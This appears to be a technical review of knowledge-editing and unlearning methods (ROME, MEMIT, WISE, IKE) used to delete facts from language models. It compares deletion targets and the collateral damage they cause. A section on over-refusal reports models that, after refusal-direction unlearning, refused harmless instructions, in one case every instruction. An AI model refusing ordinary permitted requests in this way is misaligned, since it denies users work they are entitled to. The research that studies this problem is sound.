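Every neighbour receives a fraction of the edit's residual, so a target that needs a longer residual should do more damage. This might explain why fact erasure does more damage than "I don't know", but it remains a hypothesis because Patil and colleagues don't report the lengths of their residuals.

The direction in which an edit moves the value may matter more than the length of the move. Length alone can't easily explain the result for "dummy", because the search should have to move the value a long way to produce such an unlikely word, yet the neighbouring facts are damaged little. All the neighbours in this test have the same correct answer as the deleted fact, so an edit that makes "Paris" less likely for the Eiffel Tower also makes it less likely for the Louvre. Raising "Rome" promotes a word that was already a plausible answer for the Louvre.

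Suppose the model's raw scores for both buildings are 10 for Paris, 8 for Rome and 0 for "dummy", and the Louvre's scores change by a fifth as much as the edited building's.

| Edit to the Eiffel Tower | Winner's lead there | Scores for the Louvre afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rome +8, Paris −4 | 10 | Rome 9.6, Paris 9.2 |
| "Dummy" +20 | 10 | Paris 10, Rome 8, "dummy" 4 |

For the Eiffel Tower, both edits give their new answer the top score by the same margin. The edit towards the false answer also makes that answer score highest for the Louvre, while the edit towards "dummy", though larger, leaves the Louvre's answer unchanged. In a real model, later layers transform the value before it turns into scores, so this example shows only that a long residual can do less harm than a short one.

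A simpler cause of the Llama-2 results might be the cap that Patil and colleagues put on how far the value could move in that model. If most searches reached the cap, the residuals would have had similar lengths for every target, and the neighbours would have lost similar amounts. Anyone who repeats the experiment could check this by recording each edit's residual.

### Other facts about the same subject

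Neighbour tests don't measure how changing the Eiffel Tower's location in a model affects the model's answers about its height or colour. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested this with 1,683 single edits to GPT-J, each writing a false object. They counted how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the newly written one.

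| Editor | Other subjects | Other facts about the edited subject | Other subjects, with the edited sentence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 79.7% | 62.0% |
| ROME | 79.5% | 11.9% | 30.4% |
| MEMIT | 82.5% | 17.4% | 30.6% |

The usual neighbour score, in the first column of figures, hardly changes, while the model loses most of its knowledge of the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may also complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". On such prompts, the ROME-edited model gave the newly written object an average probability of 48.4 per cent and the true answer 3.3 per cent.

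Wang and colleagues trace much of this to what they call attention drift, in which later layers put too much attention on the last token of the edited subject and too little on the rest of the question. The more the attention weights had changed, the more probable the wrong answer was (a correlation of 0.62 for questions about the same subject). When they ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the wrong answer's probability fell by 54 per cent on one of their two tests and by 90 per cent on the other.

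Their remedy is to penalise, during editing, the attention heads that drift most. This more than doubled some of the scores and lowered the success rate of the edits by only 0.19 per cent. The result is a little surprising, because Holmov and colleagues found that extra attention suppresses the old answer. Perhaps an edit needs only some of the drift.

No one has run this test on deletions. A refusal or a dummy would probably spread in the same way, since the search for v* also raises the probability of a chosen string. A user who asked how tall the tower is would then get "I don't know". Fact erasure and maximum entropy promote no string, so they might make the other answers vague instead. The spread is useful if a private person wants everything about them removed, but if a politician wants only one old address removed, losing the model's other facts about them is probably the most serious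 damage the edit can do.

Some facts about the subject should be deleted too, however. A model that still places the Eiffel Tower beside the Seine has in effect kept the fact that it is in Paris. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT fail to carry a change over to related facts because they only block retrieval of the old answer. A test of retained knowledge should leave out facts that imply the deleted one, because otherwise it would count the Seine answer as a success.

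### Four hundred deletions

A developer who receives deletion requests has to make many edits, and small losses can accumulate. On Llama-2, each deletion by Patil and colleagues lowered accuracy on random facts by about 3 points. If these losses were additive, 30 deletions would lower it by 90 points.

*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) tested a much larger number. The starting point was a Llama-2-7B model that had learned the 4,000 questions and answers about TOFU's 200 invented authors. The researchers made one edit for each question in a tenth of the data, or about 400 edits, with three editors and three targets:

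- "Dummy" was the same single word for every question.
- An incorrect answer was a false sentence in the same form as the true one. For example, it gave an author's genre as science fiction instead of historical fiction.
- An avoidant answer was a short reply, written by GPT-4, that professed ignorance and then offered something related.

The researchers designed the avoidant target to acknowledge the topic without revealing the answer. They thought this would give the model more information about what to forget than "dummy" does. They also expected longer and less direct targets to make the edits less precise.

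In the table, "edit success" is accuracy on the new targets and "unrelated answers" is accuracy on questions that the edits should not affect. The forgetting test compares the edited model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors, and the edited model passes if the p-value is above 0.05. Utility combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. The reference model's utility is 0.614.

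| Editor | Target | Edit success | Unrelated answers | Forgetting test (p) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | "Dummy" | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| ROME | Incorrect | 0.05 | 0.04 | – | – |
| ROME | Avoidant | 0.09 | 0.03 | – | – |
| WISE | "Dummy" | 0.10 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.610 |
| WISE | Incorrect | 0.61 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.603 |
| WISE | Avoidant | 0.88 | 1.00 | below 0.001 | 0.612 |
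| IKE | "Dummy" | 1.00 | 0.89 | below 0.001 | 0.338 |
| IKE | Incorrect | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| IKE | Avoidant | 1.00 | 0.92 | below 0.001 | 0.452 |

ROME, the only closed-form editor of the three, passed the forgetting test with "dummy" but removed three quarters of the model's utility. The damage was greatest on the topics closest to the deleted facts. After an edit meant to delete facts about 20 invented authors, the model could hardly answer questions about any author, but it kept much of its general knowledge. For the authors whose facts were meant to be kept, the overlap with true answers was 0.09, compared with 0.98 for the reference model. For real authors it was 0.13 compared with 0.92, and for general facts 0.63 compared with 0.90.

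After ROME edits with the two longer targets, the model often produced no output, so the table has no scores for them. The answers it did produce were gibberish, such as a long run of "the" and "elements". Trying other learning rates and other limits on the size of the change did not restore the model.

IKE with incorrect answers has the best combination of forgetting and utility, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights still has every deleted fact. WISE's high utility is even less informative, because the model never used WISE's side memory when generating text in this experiment and so kept giving the original answers.

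None of the four training-based unlearning methods in the comparison passed the forgetting test, and two reduced utility to zero. ROME with "dummy" was therefore the only change to the weights that passed, but few people would want to use the resulting model.

### Target length or the number of edits

The researchers blame ROME's collapse on both the repeated edits and the complexity of the longer targets. Repeated edits alone seem able to do serious harm, since only 31 per cent of unrelated answers survived when the target was the single word "dummy". In a check on zsRE, whose answers are short, the same software and model scored 98 per cent on unrelated questions. Full-sentence targets did far worse than "dummy" at the same number of edits, so length seems to matter too.

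However, "dummy" was also the same for all 400 questions, while the sentences were all different. Each new edit also affects the subjects of earlier edits, pushing them towards the newly written text. This reinforces the earlier edits if the text is always "dummy", but pushes those subjects towards the wrong sentence if it changes each time. After hundreds of edits, this could explain much of the gap between 99 and 5 per cent edit success, even if length made no difference.

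Li and colleagues provide better evidence on how the number of edits affects the model, because all their targets were refusals. With 40 separate edits, ROME scored only 0.04 on retained questions. The model stayed usable when 16 merged edits covered 80 facts, twice as many as before.

But editing many facts doesn't always ruin a model. When Holmov and colleagues used MEMIT to write 1,000 short false answers into GPT-2 XL in a single batch, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 17.8 to 17.9. Separate ROME edits, each made to a fresh copy of the same model, raised it to 44.5 on average and to over a million in extreme cases. ROME did much less damage to Llama-3.2 3B, whose perplexity rose from 9.46 to 9.59. MEMIT also deleted tens of thousands of facts with an end-of-text token and did little damage, as the comparison with LAW showed.

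Yet Llama2-7B collapsed when Li and colleagues used MEMIT to write only 40 refusals. Those refusals were longer than an end-of-text token, so length may have contributed, but the model was different and the edits may have been applied differently. Repeated edits seem to be enough to cause a collapse, at least with ROME. Longer targets probably cause it sooner, but nobody has tested the effect of their length separately from that of their variety.

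### What a shared target does to a batch

A shared target may protect earlier edits from later ones and still be worse for everything else. The formula for MEMIT shows why. Suppose a batch of n facts has a single new value v̄. Let K hold the keys of the deleted subjects, C the statistics of ordinary text, and **1** a column of n ones. The residuals are then R = v̄**1**ᵀ − WK, and the weight change splits into two parts:

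ΔW = v̄ uᵀ − WK Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

u = (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ K**1**

The part with the minus sign removes the old values. The other part, v̄uᵀ, writes the replacement by adding v̄, scaled by the score uᵀk′, to the output for every key k′.

The vector u is also the solution to a familiar problem. It minimises

Σ(uᵀkᵢ − 1)² + uᵀCu

where the sum runs over the deleted subjects. In other words, uᵀk′ is the linear rule that comes closest to giving 1 for every deleted subject and 0 for ordinary text. A shared refusal therefore turns the edited layer into a simple classifier for "looks like a deleted subject", and the layer adds the refusal in proportion to the score. If a developer deletes facts about 40 chemists, another chemist might score 0.4 and receive 40 per cent of the refusal value.

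Separate false answers give the update no single direction of this kind, although 40 wrong cities would still share whatever makes a value look like a city. The rule also has an obvious general feature to use if the 40 subjects are all chemists, or all invented authors. If they have nothing in common, it has no such feature, and most bystanders should score near zero. Hossain and Kagal's "dummy" results fit this account, since the damage was worst for other authors. But Hossain and Kagal don't report how many of the wrong answers were "dummy", so ordinary corruption could also explain the pattern.

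The algebra assumes that the search finds the same v̄ for every fact. In practice the vectors differ somewhat, and only their shared part behaves as described. The refusal-state method of Shen and colleagues uses a shared direction by design. It adds this direction at every token of a forgotten question, including ordinary words such as "What was the date", which occur in many questions that the model should still answer.

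### Evidence of over-refusal

The most striking evidence for such a spread comes from gradient training. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained models to forget hazardous biology and hacking by pushing the models' hidden states on that material in one fixed direction. They compared a random direction with one that separates harmful from harmless instructions and that the models associate with refusing. They then gave the models harmless instructions and counted refusals by searching their replies for stock phrases.

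| Model | Refusals before | After random direction | After refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |

Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction, but its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge fell only from 63.8 to 62.5 per cent, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

A closed-form edit may have a much smaller effect, because training can change several matrices over many steps, and this refusal direction represents harmfulness, not ignorance. Worryingly, though, neither method explicitly protects the way a model responds to everyday instructions. Huu-Tien and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the material to preserve, and MEMIT also estimates C from Wikipedia.

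A meaningless direction is not always safe either. After training with a random direction, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93 per cent of the favourable film reviews it had to classify. Before training, it had given a valid answer for all of them.

Comparisons on TOFU are also some evidence against a shared refusal. *TULIP* reports how much other knowledge models kept after forgetting a tenth of the benchmark's authors. LUNAR pushes hidden states towards refusal, and RMU pushes them in a random direction. TULIP, the paper's own method, removes the part of the state that points to the answer without replacing it.

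| Model | LUNAR | RMU | TULIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

LUNAR did the most damage to all three models, though it also made them forget more thoroughly than RMU did. On the invented contracts in PISTOL, however, LUNAR kept the most knowledge in two of three models, scoring 0.87 in Llama2-7B against 0.81 for TULIP and 0.69 for RMU. These methods differ in much more than their targets, so the figures are weak evidence about refusals themselves.

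The model trained to answer "No idea" also refused some neighbouring questions. For closed-form edits, nobody has published a comparable count.

### How to separate the causes

An experiment could separate the effects of target length, target variety and the number of deleted facts by comparing four sets of targets, which would be one shared word, a different word for each fact, one shared sentence, and a different sentence for each fact. It would delete 1, 10, 100 and 400 facts with each set, using ROME one edit at a time, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit both in sequence and in a single batch. If length causes the collapse, the model should collapse early with both sets of sentences. If variety causes it, the model should collapse with the different words but not with the shared sentence. Testing fact erasure and maximum entropy as well would show what happens when the edit has no target string.

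The edits would have to suppress the old answer equally well, because otherwise the weakest edit would appear to do the least damage. Researchers should also record the length and direction of each residual to test the explanation for the single-edit results.

The test questions should cover subjects with the same answer as the deleted fact, similar subjects with different answers, other facts about the deleted subject, and unrelated harmless instructions. For every wrong answer, the researchers would note whether it was the replacement, another plausible answer or gibberish. If the wrong answers are mostly "dummy" or "I don't know", the shared replacement has spread to facts that weren't deleted, and varying the replacements or deleting fewer related facts at a time might help. If they are mostly gibberish, the edits have damaged the layer more generally, and a different replacement probably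 won't help.
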